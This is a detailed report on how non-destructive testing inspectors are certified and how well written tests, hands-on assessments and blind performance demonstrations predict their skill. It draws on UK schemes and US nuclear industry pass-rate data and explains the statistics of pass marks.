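# Certifying Auditors and Evaluators for Safety Work: Written Tests and Hands-on Assessment

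## How inspectors and auditors are certified, and how a test is judged

Certification of persons is a formal statement by a certifying body that an individual meets stated competence requirements. It matters most where the customer cannot judge the work. When the owner of a pressure vessel pays for a weld inspection, a report that the weld is sound looks the same whether the inspector examined it properly or missed a crack. People who depend on bridge inspections, baggage screening, nursing-home surveys or checks of AI systems have the same problem. AI evaluators design, run or interpret tests of a system's capabilities or behaviour, while AI auditors check a developer's systems, claims or procedures against stated criteria and report the result.

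Certifying bodies rely mainly on written examinations and hands-on assessments. A written examination tests knowledge, usually with multiple-choice questions on paper or screen. In a hands-on assessment, the candidate does the job, or a close copy of it, and an examiner scores the result. The nuclear industry calls this performance demonstration. Many inspection trades have used one or both kinds of test for decades, but few studies have followed the people who passed to see how well they then inspected.

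### The parts of a qualification

Non-destructive testing (NDT), the search for flaws in metal and other materials without cutting them open, has unusually detailed rules. An ultrasonic inspector moves a probe over a weld, sends high-frequency sound into the metal and reads the echoes for signs of a crack. In Britain, one route into that job is CSWIP, the Certification Scheme for Personnel, which TWI Certification runs from Cambridge. It has three levels. Level 1 inspectors work from written instructions under supervision, Level 2 inspectors choose the technique and interpret the results, and Level 3 inspectors establish the procedures.

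To be eligible under TWI Certification's *Requirements for the Certification of Personnel Engaged in Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), a candidate must be able to read very small print at 30 centimetres and must have taken a colour-vision test within the previous five years. Certificate holders repeat the reading check every year. Training in conventional ultrasonics takes eight days for Level 1 and ten more for Level 2, of which up to a third may take place on the job.

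The scheme also requires 45 days of experience for Level 1 and another 135 for Level 2, so someone who goes straight to Level 2 needs 180. A senior person at the employer, a major client or a referee vouches for the days, but nobody scores the work done on them. Half the experience may come from an approved intensive practical course where each day counts as up to five, so 18 days on a course can replace 90 in industry. A candidate may also take the examination first and complete the experience within two years afterwards.

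Candidates who pass the written and hands-on tests receive a certificate that lasts five years. To renew it, they must show reasonably continuous work and some professional development, and then either pass a shortened hands-on assessment or submit a record of activity worth 100 points. A day of testing earns two points, up to 95 over the five years, and membership of an NDT society can supply the other five. A Level 2 inspector in steady work can therefore renew once without another hands-on assessment. At ten years, Level 1 and 2 holders can no longer use points and must requalify to stay certified, by passing a hands-on assessment with no multiple-choice paper. Level 3 holders may use points again.

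### Certificates, accreditation and licences

TWI Certification certifies people, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits TWI Certification, formally recognising it as competent to certify. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB, 2026) accredits certifying bodies in the United States in the same way. An accreditation body examines how the certifying organisation runs its scheme but does not pass or fail inspectors.

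A licence, such as a physician's, is permission from the state to practise, and working without one is an offence. Certification is voluntary in principle, but governments can require it and customers often write it into contracts, so in practice an inspector may be unable to work without it.

A valid certificate alone does not authorize its holder to carry out tests for an employer. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) runs a parallel scheme called PCN, and its *PCN certification eligibility and examination requirements for persons engaged in non-destructive testing* (2025) requires employers to give certified staff an "authority to operate" before they test anything on the employer's behalf.

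### One certificate in detail

TWI Certification's *Examination Content and Syllabus details for CSWIP-ISO-NDT-11/93-R scheme* (July 2026 edition) sets a five-part exam for Level 2 ultrasonic weld inspectors.

| Part | What the candidate does | Time allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | Answers 40 multiple-choice questions on ultrasonic testing | 80 minutes | 70% |
| Specific theory | Answers 20 multiple-choice questions on testing welds | 60 minutes | 70% |
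| General practical | Checks the equipment and maps laminations (flat internal separations) in a plate | 60 minutes | 70% |
| Specific practical | Tests and reports on welded samples: two for butt welds in plate, three for butt welds in pipe | 2.5 hours | 70% |
| Instruction writing | Writes an instruction that a Level 1 inspector could follow | 60 minutes | 70% |

The 70% pass mark applies to each part separately, so a high theory score cannot make up for a poor hands-on result. On the theory papers, it means 28 correct answers out of 40 and 14 out of 20. The examiner picks the samples. It is unclear whether the 2.5 hours covers one welded sample or the whole set, but Level 1 candidates get five hours for two welds, which suggests that it is per sample. Anyone who fails a part may retake it up to twice within a year, normally after waiting at least 30 days.

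The meaning of 70% is less clear on the hands-on parts. TWI Certification's general requirements and ultrasonic syllabus do not state how many marks a candidate loses for missing a crack or reporting one that is not there. A mark of 70% does not guarantee that the inspector finds 70% of flaws. BINDT, the other British scheme, is more explicit on some points. It requires 70% on each specimen, and its weld candidates must also find all the laminations on the test centre's master record of the plate and measure thickness to within 10%.

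At Level 3, by contrast, TWI Certification gives candidates who already hold Level 2 no specimen to test. They answer 145 multiple-choice questions and complete a five-hour exercise in writing a procedure. That may suit a job that consists largely of writing procedures for others, but the Level 3 certificate adds no new evidence about whether its holder can find a crack.

### Who does the certifying

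In the central schemes CSWIP and PCN, an outside body examines candidates against ISO 9712, the international standard for non-destructive testing personnel. Its current edition is ISO's *Non-destructive testing* (2021). Inspectors keep these certificates when they change employers. Under SNT-TC-1A, a recommended practice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), the employer draws up a "written practice", then trains, tests and certifies its own staff. ASNT's *Explaining Employer-Based Certification Programs* states that ASNT is not responsible for the result. According to ASNT's *10 Key SHALLS of SNT-TC-1A*, the employer may alter the provisions on training, experience, testing and recertification but may not drop them. This arrangement lets a company test people on the parts they will inspect, but the company also decides whether they pass, even when it needs inspectors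 urgently.

ISO/IEC 17024 is the standard for bodies that certify people centrally. Its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaces one from 2012. The final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires a body that both trains and certifies people to show how it controls the threat to its impartiality. It also requires human oversight and validation by subject experts for any use of AI in certification. The February 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) requires a certification body to analyse the job, identify the competence each task needs, and check at set intervals that its examinations are still valid and reliable. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) counts job analysis among the core concepts that the revision leaves unchanged.

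### What it means for a test to work

ISO defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what the certification scheme intends it to measure. Because each scheme sets its own aim, a certification body could meet this definition with a careful knowledge test and never learn whether the people it certifies inspect well, so it helps to treat that as a separate question.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the job. Certifying bodies usually argue for it from the job analysis. If inspectors must size flaws in pipe welds, for example, the test should include that task. The welded samples in the CSWIP examination therefore have higher content validity than the theory papers, since a person can know how sound reflects from a crack and still misread the screen. But hands-on assessments also omit parts of the job, because candidates examine clean samples on a bench, while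 inspectors may have to work on scaffolding, on rusty metal or at the end of a night shift.

Predictive validity is how closely test scores track later job performance. Researchers usually report it as a correlation. At 0, the scores don't help predict who will do well, and at 1, they rank everyone correctly. To measure it, researchers record the scores, wait for people to work, rate the work by a method that does not depend on the test, and compare the ratings with the scores. Most estimates come from hiring research and medicine.

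A test cannot predict anything if its results are mostly luck. ISO uses "reliability" to mean the consistency of examination scores across times, places, versions of the examination and examiners. If one examiner passes a report that another would fail, the result depends partly on who marks it. A test must also cover the right subject, because a multiple-choice paper can give very consistent scores on the wrong one.

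Range restriction causes trouble even when a study is otherwise sound. Only people who pass get to do the job, so a researcher who compares scores with later work sees only the upper part of the scores. The people at the bottom, whose failures would have shown the test to be useful, never inspect anything. Among those who remain, everyone scored fairly well, and small differences in score drown in all the other things that affect performance. The size of the effect follows from a standard formula, which assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter:

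r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, r′ is the correlation among those who passed, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those who passed divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. If r is 0.50 and the standard deviation among passing candidates is half that of all candidates (u = 0.5), a study of those who passed will show a correlation of about 0.28. A low published correlation may therefore mean that the test is weak, or that a decent test had already screened out weak candidates.

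Probability of detection (POD) measures an inspector's skill more directly than a correlation does. It is the chance that an inspector finds a flaw of a given kind and size. POD generally rises with flaw size, so a single figure with no size attached is close to meaningless. Inspectors can also make false calls, which are reports of a flaw where there is none. To measure POD or false calls, the examiner needs planted flaws, which are defects whose presence and location the examiner knows. The fairest test is a blind one, in which the candidate does not know the number or location of the flaws.

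Suppose a blind test has 100 short sections of weld, 20 with a planted crack of the same size and 80 sound. One inspector reports 22 cracks, of which 18 are real and four are false calls. That gives an estimated probability of detection (POD) of 18 out of 20, or 90%, and a false-call rate of 4 out of 80, or 5%. A second inspector calls every section cracked, so both rates are 100%. POD alone would rank the second inspector first, even though calling every section cracked does nothing to separate cracked welds from sound ones. A test should therefore be scored on both rates, and someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other, because an inspector who reports every faint echo will catch more cracks but also send more sound welds for repair.

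### Why performance in the field is hard to measure

It is hard to judge certificates by how certified people perform on the job, because in most inspection work nobody can check the inspector's findings against the true condition of the item. An inspector is hired to examine a weld because its condition is unknown. Cutting the weld open would reveal its condition but destroy it. A second inspection shows only whether two inspectors agree, and both may have missed the same crack.

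Feedback on the job also teaches inspectors to report fewer cracks, because false calls are discovered sooner than missed cracks. When an inspector reports a crack, a repair crew may grind into the metal and find nothing, and the false call is on record by the end of the week. A missed crack creates no such record. If it is found ten years later, it may have grown since the inspection or may not have existed then, so it's unclear whether the inspector should have found it.

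Serious flaws are also rare. Suppose the first inspector from the example, with a POD of 90% and a false-call rate of 5%, works at a plant where 5 weld sections in 1,000 have a crack of that size. For every 1,000 sections examined, the inspector will on average find 4.5 of the five cracks and make about 50 false calls, so only about one in twelve reported cracks is real. To meet as many cracks as the test contained, the inspector would have to examine 4,000 sections, and someone would have to know which of them were cracked. An employer could not tell this inspector from one with a POD of 60% by reviewing a year's reports, because the two differ on average by only 1.5 cracks found per 1,000 sections and no one has a list of the actual cracks.

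Certification rules do little to fill the gap. ISO defines surveillance as periodic monitoring of a certified person's performance while the certificate is valid, but lets each scheme decide whether to include it. To measure job performance, researchers often rely on supervisors' ratings, disciplinary records or the number of problems a person reports, but each of these can reflect something other than skill at finding flaws. The alternative is to test people who already hold certificates on planted flaws, as the nuclear industry does with its ultrasonic examiners.

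## Ultrasonic examiners: certified staff in blind tests

Ultrasonic examiners must pass a blind test before they can inspect welds in US nuclear power plants, even if they already hold a certificate. Many fail the first time. Their results are some of the best evidence on how much a certificate guarantees, though they are easy to overinterpret.

### Missed cracks in reactor piping

US nuclear plants follow a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and Section XI covers inspections during a plant's working life. Its first edition, in 1970, specified in detail how to calibrate the ultrasonic equipment, which angles to use and which echoes to record. ASME had adapted these rules from factory practice, assuming that detailed instructions would make inspections reliable. Nobody had measured whether the instructions had this effect, according to *The Technical Basis Supporting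 ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), a report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In 1975, leaks in boiling water reactor piping led the NRC to shut down every reactor of that type for inspection. The cause was intergranular stress corrosion cracking, in which stress and corrosion together crack the metal along its grain boundaries. At the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, inspectors missed large cracks in the recirculation piping that were discovered because they leaked.

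In the early 1980s the laboratory tried to improve results by writing a better procedure. It gave inspection teams more effective probes, taught them what the echoes from flaws look like and had them evaluate every signal above the background noise. In blind tests afterwards, the teams did hardly any better. The researchers concluded that no procedure could describe precisely how to tell the echo of a crack from an echo off the shape of the weld or the grain of the metal, which left much of the skill with the examiner.

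From 1983, examiners had to prove that skill on pipe sections that plants had cut out of their reactors and that contained real stress corrosion cracks. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, ran the tests at its centre in Charlotte, North Carolina. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review of blind tests in several industries, dates the start to 1982 in some chapters and 1983 in another. The programme covered one type of crack and tested people but not their equipment or procedures.

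The NRC drafted a broader scheme in 1984 and took it to a workshop in Rockville, Maryland, that November. About 60 attendees agreed that inspections had to improve, but the industry asked that ASME, rather than the NRC, write the rules. ASME published them in 1989 as Appendix VIII to Section XI. The power companies set up the Performance Demonstration Initiative (PDI) in 1991 to carry them out, and the first candidates took its tests in 1994. In 1999, about 25 years after the 1975 leaks, the NRC made Appendix VIII a general requirement, phased in over three years.

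### Qualifying the procedure, the equipment and the person

Appendix VIII requires proof that the procedure, the equipment and the person can all do the job. The procedure is tested first. In practice, the test uses a blind set of 30 or more flaws, sometimes close to 100, and an examiner following the procedure must detect every flaw within its scope. The procedure must also state the criteria for each decision so that another examiner can apply them.

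The procedure names the make and model of the equipment, and its owner must control any software. Under the old rules, an ultrasonic instrument qualified if it was calibrated and its response was linear. Now, if the manufacturer revises the software, the owner must show that the system still works, either by testing it on a smaller set of flaws or by analyzing the changes.

Each examiner then uses a qualified procedure in a blind test on a smaller set of specimens. The test limits both missed flaws and false calls. The pass mark varies with the size of the test, so a candidate might have to find eight flaws out of ten, or all five if there are only five. ASME meant the test to screen out weak examiners, not to measure each person's probability of detection (POD), which would have taken far more specimens.

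A 1984 US Air Force study included in EPRI's review shows why it makes sense to test people with their equipment. Inspectors looked for cracks in titanium panels using fluorescent dye and an ultraviolet lamp. They found 18% of the cracks under the dimmest lamp and 50% under the brightest. But the four detection rates by lamp brightness nearly match rates listed for individual inspectors, so the best inspector may have had the brightest lamp. Testing inspectors with their equipment gives a usable measure of their combined performance even when the two effects can't be separated.

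The blind test is required in addition to the certificate, so candidates have already been certified as competent when they take it. A companion rule, Appendix VII, requires written examinations and minimum hours of training and experience, according to EPRI's *Technical Basis for Nondestructive Examination Experience Requirements for ASME Section XI* (2021).

### How certified examiners did

Between September 1985 and July 1987, 182 candidates in 27 classes took EPRI's test for stress corrosion cracks. Nearly all were already certified in ultrasonics at Level 2 or 3. Only 19% to 34% passed crack detection at the first attempt, and 27% to 70% passed after repeat attempts. EPRI does not explain the ranges, which may reflect different classes or versions of the test. The course also included general and specific written papers, and 18% of candidates passed both the written and practical tests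 at the first attempt.

Early pass rates on the PDI tests were higher than the 52% average on the older EPRI test. By 1995, 77 of 121 candidates had passed detection of stress corrosion cracks and 29 of 45 had passed on other flaws, which is 64% in both cases. Most of the PDI candidates had already passed the older test, so the higher rate doesn't prove that examiners had improved. The tests also differed in the number of stress corrosion cracks, with ten in the older test and as few as three in a PDI set.

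*Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, by Cumblidge and D'Agostino, gives the fullest later figures, which cover 2011 to late 2014. It reports manual and encoded inspection separately. In encoded inspection, the equipment records the probe's position along with the echo. PDI allows three attempts a year.

| Detection test | Manual: passed first time | Manual: passed within three attempts | Encoded: passed first time | Encoded: passed within three attempts |
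|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel pipe, no stress corrosion cracks | 29 of 60 (48%) | 80% | – | – |
| Stainless steel pipe, with stress corrosion cracks | 41 of 65 (63%) | 82% | 14 of 17 (82%) | 82% |
| Requalification on stress corrosion cracks | 63 of 110 (57%) | 83% | 12 of 24 (50%) | 79% |
| Ferritic (ordinary) steel pipe | 62 of 125 (50%) | 81% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 73% |
| Weld overlay (extra weld metal laid over a pipe weld) | 32 of 44 (73%) | 86% | – | – |
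| Weld between dissimilar metals | 13 of 16 (81%) | 100% | 14 of 19 (74%) | 95% |

Across the six manual tests, candidates passed 240 of 420 first attempts (57%). Some people probably took more than one of the tests. After up to three attempts, 347 of the 420 (83%) had passed. Of the 73 who had not, only three had failed three times. The other 70 stopped after one or two failures, and PDI did not record why. Some may have given up, and others may have planned to return later.

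The pass rates do not follow the difficulty of the inspection. Welds between dissimilar metals are hard to examine, yet 81% of manual candidates passed that test first time, compared with 48% on plain stainless steel. Cumblidge and D'Agostino, who both worked at the NRC, attribute this to more elaborate procedures and to how the welds are prepared. Plants normally grind dissimilar-metal welds flat so the probe can sit directly on them. On stainless steel pipe, the examiner may have to work around a raised weld.

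Requalification candidates have all passed the stress corrosion test before and must pass it again every three years. Among manual candidates, 57% passed requalification at the first attempt, slightly below the 63% for newcomers. The average in EPRI's 2008 review was also 57%. The NRC and the industry had expected requalification candidates to do better than newcomers, since the initial test should have removed the weakest. Encoded candidates did much worse on requalification than newcomers did on the initial test, although with 24 and 17 people that gap is imprecise.

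According to EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2007), the NRC worried that examiners were losing their skill between tests. Cumblidge and D'Agostino doubted this. They thought that most candidates have similar skill and that chance decides many results on such a short test, so someone who passes one year can fail three years later without having got worse. They also thought that a failed requalification was no reason to distrust the person's earlier inspections. Still, the rates provide no evidence that three more years of field work made anyone better.

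Pass rates may also be low because employers send people who are not ready. NRC staff cite anecdotes in slides that some groups use the PDI tests as training. If that were common, low pass rates would reflect the choice of candidates as much as the quality of certified examiners. But unskilled people rarely pass even with three tries, and 82% of manual candidates new to the stress corrosion test eventually passed. Cumblidge and D'Agostino calculated that unskilled candidates could have made up at most about a fifth of the group.

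Candidates who fail may still be good at detecting large cracks. In PDI's tests on reactor vessels up to 2001, everyone who examined the vessel from the inside, including those who failed, found every crack of at least 6.35 millimetres (a quarter of an inch). Most vessel candidates had to find all of seven to ten flaws to pass, so a pass rate of 57% is very different from a 57% probability of detection. PDI could not tell the NRC how many people had failed because of false calls.

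Pass rates for later years are harder to find. The programme continues, and the papers for a January meeting between the NRC and the industry include a presentation on it (NRC, 2026).

### Blind tests outside the nuclear industry

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, has its own blind test for ultrasonic examiners. Each candidate receives four welded specimens and must score about 80% on each of four tasks: finding the flaws, identifying the type of each flaw found, placing it correctly in relation to the weld, and recognizing sound sections as sound.

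EPRI reports that 136 of 295 API examinations, or 46.1%, ended in a pass. The review's counts of passes and failures add up to 291, but excluding the four missing results would raise the rate only to 46.7%. The total counts examinations, so people who failed and tried again may appear more than once. An earlier report, from 2001, gave a pass rate of 30% among certified personnel. The examiners may have improved, or they may have learned how to prepare for this test. EPRI does not date the 295 examinations, and recent figures are scarce for both API and nuclear examinations.

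*NDE Personnel Qualification and Performance to AWS Structural and Bridge Welding Codes* (Hay, 2025) describes a similar test for steel construction. The American Welding Society's code for buildings in earthquake zones includes an examination with at least 20 flaw signals, and projects often use it to check Level 2 technicians before approving them. Candidates need a detection score of at least 0.87 and a false-call score of no more than 0.15. Hay considers the ASME and API tests comparable or stricter. He gives no pass rates, but customers would have little reason to ask for this extra test if they trusted the certificate alone.

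In Britain, researchers in the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI) measured how well operators detected flaws, without setting a pass mark. For the first trial, published in 1999, they built test pieces that resembled real plant components and set them up with the awkward access found on site. Sixteen operators searched for 20 flaws. The best three each found 14 (70%), the weakest found 6 (30%), and the operators made few false calls. The researchers then cut the pieces open to check what was inside.

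The operators in that trial were well qualified and did well on a simple shape, but they did worse as the shapes became more complicated. Larger flaws were not reliably easier to find. Every operator found the easiest flaw, but only 6% found the hardest. The researchers concluded that even a general qualification combined with a general procedure does not ensure good detection on complex components.

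The second trial, PANI II, had 30 operators and six specimens, including two nozzle welds and a piece of industrial plant with a real crack. On average the operators found about half the flaws, and individual results ranged from 30% to 80%. One group of ten used the standard procedure, another used an improved procedure and the third had extra training. John Thompson, whose account of the results EPRI reprints, objected that the groups contained different people, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the procedure or the training. He would have tested the same ten operators three times. That would have removed the differences between groups, but the operators would have known the specimens by the third round.

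Thompson was not surprised by the 50%. He said that 30% to 40% of candidates failed when they came to recertify under PCN, the British scheme described earlier, even though most had taken refresher training first. His figure leaves out people who kept only some of the weld categories on their certificates, because the scheme did not count them as failures.

### A practical test that nearly everyone passes

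Most of the US examiners who struggled with blind tests had already passed some kind of hands-on assessment, since employers who follow SNT-TC-1A must give one at Levels 1 and 2. The scoring determines whether such an assessment shows that someone can find flaws.

A July 2024 article in ASNT's magazine *Materials Evaluation* describes a typical scoring sheet for visual inspection. The recommended practice calls for a ten-point checklist but leaves the details to the employer. In the example, the examiner marks ten items, worth 10 points each, as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The items include surface condition, equipment use, the report, safety precautions and health. The pass mark is 70%, and most candidates score 90% or more.

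Only three of the ten items on this sheet cover identifying flaws, evaluating them, and deciding whether to accept or reject the part. A candidate who got all three wrong and did everything else properly would score exactly 70% and pass.

The article proposes a different scoring sheet, with 100 points divided unequally. Interpreting what is on the part and deciding what to do about it counts for 40 points, and candidates must earn at least 32 of them, so tidy paperwork could no longer make up for overlooked flaws. They also need at least 8 of the 10 points for choosing equipment and materials, and 80 points overall. Health and safety together count for 5 points.

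This is one author's example from visual testing, and ultrasonic practicals may be stricter. But it shows that a certificate can include a hands-on assessment and still be weak evidence that its holder can detect flaws. The API and PDI tests avoid this by scoring detection separately, so a good report cannot offset a missed crack.

### Years of experience and natural aptitude

Experience made no visible difference in the nuclear tests, although certification rules put great weight on it. Among 32 PDI candidates in two groups, EPRI found no positive relationship between performance and years spent in non-destructive testing, in ultrasonics or on piping. According to EPRI, a Swedish study came to the same conclusion. With only 32 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the American study could have missed a modest benefit. It also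 left out beginners, who might have shown the largest difference, because candidates needed enough experience to enter the test.

Recorded hours can be a poor measure of practice. For many years, US nuclear rules let an examiner who spent a 12-hour day on four inspection methods, three hours on each, claim the full 12 hours for every method, for a total of 48 hours of experience. ASME dropped the rule in the 1990s, but EPRI estimates that the change did not affect plants until at least the mid-to-late 2000s. EPRI now argues that the remaining requirements for hours are arbitrary and should be lowered.

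Recent practice may matter more than total years of experience. The Air Force study found no clear link between length of experience and performance. It also compared three pairs of inspectors who used fluorescent dye, each pair on the same line and test set. In each pair, one inspector did this work for most or all of the week and the other only filled in occasionally. The regular inspectors found 76%, 50% and 81% of the flaws, and their occasional counterparts found 60%, 30% and 59%, respectively. But in two of the pairs the regular inspector also made more false calls, so the regulars may have found more flaws partly because they were more willing to report them.

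EPRI had more success with its Dynamic Inspection Aptitude Test. The test measures general cognitive ability, abstract reasoning and the ability to picture objects in space, which an ultrasonic examiner needs to work out where in the metal an echo came from. EPRI states that the scores were highly reliable and predicted inspection staff's job performance. However, EPRI does not give a correlation in the review and developed the test itself, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a general aptitude test may help to pick out good examiners without having them search a weld for cracks.

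### What the results imply about written examinations

Blind tests in two countries and several industries show that a certificate does not guarantee skill at detecting flaws. EPRI found that first-attempt pass rates for experienced, certified examiners were rarely above 50%. A plant that relied on the certificate alone would have hired many people who could not pass a realistic test at the time.

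Written scores may still predict performance in blind tests. Nearly everyone in these tests had already passed written examinations, so range restriction is extreme. Suppose 57% of certified examiners pass a blind test, but only 10% of applicants who failed the written examinations would have passed it. The examinations would then be a useful filter, but the figures for certified examiners alone would be the same as they are now.

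Many of these certificates already required a hands-on assessment, so the low pass rates are evidence against those assessments as well as the written tests. If the ASNT checklist is representative, some of the assessments were very easy. The first PANI trial suggests that examiners may also do well on a fair practical test with ordinary welds but badly on a nozzle or a stress corrosion crack.

Above all, none of these reports compares a person's written score with the same person's blind-test result. The EPRI course of 1985–87 gave both kinds of test to the same 182 people, but the 2008 review gives only group pass rates, which cannot show whether candidates who scored 95% on the theory paper found more cracks than those who scored 71%. The industry itself suspected a connection. When PDI discussed low pass rates with the NRC in 2013, it listed a lack of fundamental knowledge among the gaps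 to investigate. Appendix VII still requires written examinations for the people who go on to PDI's tests, so a researcher with access to both sets of records could compare them without testing anyone again.

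## How a hands-on pass mark is set, and whether it holds in the field

A blind test has to be short to be practical, so it contains few flaws, and luck can let a weak inspector pass or make a good one fail. The pass mark determines how often each of these errors happens. The US nuclear industry's reasoning about pass marks is public, as are several cases in which inspections using qualified procedures later missed cracks in power plants.

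### The chance of passing

When ASME's committee designed Appendix VIII, the nuclear blind-test rules, it considered a test that would establish each inspector's probability of detection (POD) with a stated level of confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that an inspector's POD is at least 90% takes at least 29 flaws, and with only 29 the inspector must find every one. An inspector with a true POD of 95% would do that only 23% of the time, so a fair test would need even more flaws. According to the NRC's report on the technical basis, the committee was put off by the cost of the specimens, especially for reactor vessels, and by the time each candidate would need.

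It chose a short screening test instead and used a binomial formula to set the pass mark. Cumblidge and D'Agostino give the formula in their NRC paper:

P = Σ [M! / (k!(M − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = C to k = M

P is the candidate's chance of passing and p is the candidate's POD. M is the number of cracked weld sections in the test, C is the number the candidate must find to pass, and k is the number the candidate finds. M! means M × (M − 1) × … × 1.

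Suppose a candidate must find at least eight of ten cracks to pass. The chance of finding the first eight and missing the last two is p⁸(1 − p)². There are 45 ways to choose which two cracks to miss, so the chance of finding exactly eight is 45p⁸(1 − p)². The factorials in the formula give the 45. Candidates who find nine or all ten also pass, so the formula adds those chances. It assumes that every crack is equally hard to find and that finding one does not change the chance of finding the next.

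An inspector with a POD of 50% has a 5.5% chance of passing, because all 1,024 possible patterns of hits and misses are equally likely and only 56 of them have at least eight hits (45 with eight, 10 with nine and one with ten). At a POD of 90%, the chance of passing is 93%, which is the sum of the chances of finding exactly eight (19.4%), nine (38.7%) and ten (34.9%). At 74%, the inspector passes about half the time.

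The same formula gives the chance of passing tests of other lengths:

| Flaws to find | POD 50% | POD 60% | POD 74% | POD 90% | POD 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 34% | 61% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 8% | 22% | 59% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 17% | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 5% | 22% | 74% | 91% |
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 25% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

An inspector with a POD of 50% has a 3% to 6% chance of passing each of the tests that require 5 of 5, 8 of 10 and 14 of 20. An inspector with a POD of 90% almost always passes the test with 20 flaws but fails the one with five flaws 41% of the time. The committee accepted that failure rate. If it had required only 4 of 5, more good inspectors would have passed, but so would almost one in five of those with a POD of 50%.

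An inspector with a POD below 80% can still pass a test with an 80% pass mark. On the 8-of-10 test, an inspector with a POD of 60% passes one time in six, while an inspector with a POD of exactly 80% fails about one time in three.

Reactor vessel tests are stricter, since most candidates must find every flaw. The designers wanted no more than 5% of unqualified candidates to pass. EPRI reports that Patrick Heasler of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory calculated from the actual results that the figure was closer to 1%. He also found that the tests would fail at least 5% of qualified candidates.

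### A separate limit on false calls

Appendix VIII limits false calls separately. The arithmetic is the same, except that the formula adds up the chances of making each permitted number of false calls on the sound sections. A candidate must meet both limits, so the chance of passing is the two chances multiplied together.

Suppose a test requires candidates to find at least eight of ten cracks and make at most one false call on five sound sections. Someone who calls 90% of sections cracked at random has a 93% chance of passing the detection part but would meet the false-call limit only about once in 2,000 attempts. An inspector who detects 90% of cracks and makes false calls on 10% of sound sections would pass both parts 85% of the time.

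EPRI says that excessive false calls invalidate any probability of detection (POD) calculated from the same results, because a candidate who makes many of them may be unable to tell a flaw from a harmless echo.

### What retries do

The designers of Appendix VIII did not plan for retries, but the rules do not forbid them. PDI, which runs the tests, allows three attempts a year. If the chance of passing each attempt is P and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three is 1 − (1 − P)³.

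Allowing three attempts at the 8-of-10 test raises the chance of passing from 5.5% to about 15% for an inspector with a probability of detection (POD) of 50%. The chance rises from 17% to 42% for an inspector with a POD of 60%, and from about half to 87.5% for one with a POD of 74%. The committee had rejected the 4-of-5 test because about 19% of inspectors with a POD of 50% would pass it, and nearly as many would pass the 8-of-10 test if allowed three attempts.

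Retries do less harm on the 5-of-5 test. They raise the 90% inspector's chance of passing from 59% to 93%, but raise the 50% inspector's chance only from 3% to 9%. A very strict test with retries can therefore work about as well as a moderate test without them, though candidates pay for more attempts.

Real attempts may not be independent. In the six manual tests from 2011 to 2014, candidates passed 57% of first attempts, 59% of second attempts and 25 of 28 third attempts (89%). If everyone's skill had stayed the same and everyone who failed had come back, the rate should have stayed level or fallen, because the best candidates pass early and leave. The rise suggests that people learned between attempts or that weaker candidates gave up, but PDI's figures are not enough to tell which.

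### What a pass rate reveals about skill

A 50% pass rate on the 8-of-10 test could mean that every candidate has a probability of detection (POD) of 74%, or that half the candidates find every flaw and the other half find none. In the second case, the average POD would be only 50%, but the candidates who passed would have a POD of 100%.

The POD implied by a pass rate also depends on the test. If all candidates have the same POD, a 50% pass rate implies a POD of about 87% when they must find 5 of 5 flaws, but only about 67% when they must find 14 of 20. Cumblidge and D'Agostino often did not know how many flaws a PDI test had contained, so they assumed 8 of 10 except on the ferritic steel test, which they knew was 5 of 5. They then estimated that qualified inspectors' POD in the laboratory was roughly 75% to 85%, and somewhat higher on ferritic steel. They considered this estimate cautious,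 partly because they counted everyone who failed because of false calls as having missed flaws.

To narrow down the mix of skills, they looked at how many candidates passed within three attempts. If everyone had a POD of 74%, half would pass at the first attempt and 87.5% within three. If half were perfect and half hopeless, the pass rate would stay at 50% however often they tried. On the manual test with stress corrosion cracks, 63% passed at the first attempt and 82% within three. Equal skill would have given about 95% within three attempts, and a split between perfect and hopeless candidates would have given 63%, so the actual mix of skills appeared to lie between the two.

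They then simulated different groups of inspectors. For each group, they chose a spread of PODs, used the formula to work out who would pass, gave those who failed up to two more attempts, and compared the results with PDI's figures. No simple spread in which inspectors had similar skill matched both the 63% and the 82%, so they gave priority to matching the first-attempt rate. In that version, the people who passed were barely more skilled than the candidates as a whole. Their average POD was only about 1.5% higher, and 66% of them would have passed if they had immediately sat the test again.

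In another version, a fifth of candidates were unskilled, the largest share consistent with the 82% figure, and their PODs were centred on 50%. Testing then raised the average POD by 4.8%, and 77% of those who passed would have passed again. About 3% of qualified inspectors would have been unskilled.

The drop-outs make this method less informative. Of the 12 people who never passed the manual stress corrosion test, 11 had attempts left. If they had kept trying, the eventual pass rate could have been well above 82%, and closer to the rate expected if candidates were equally skilled. The requalification results are better evidence because everyone in that group had passed before. Of that group, 57% passed at the first attempt, which is much nearer to the 66% for a group of similar skill than to the 77% for a mixed one.

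### When a qualified inspector fails

Technicians often check an instrument before and after a series of measurements. If it fails the second check, they distrust the measurements in between. Some people at the NRC and in the industry wondered whether the same rule should apply to an inspector who fails requalification after three years of work in power plants.

Cumblidge and D'Agostino rejected the comparison between testing an inspector and checking an instrument. An instrument normally passes its check every time, so a failure means something has changed, whereas an inspector with a steady probability of detection (POD) of 74% fails the 8-of-10 test about half the time.

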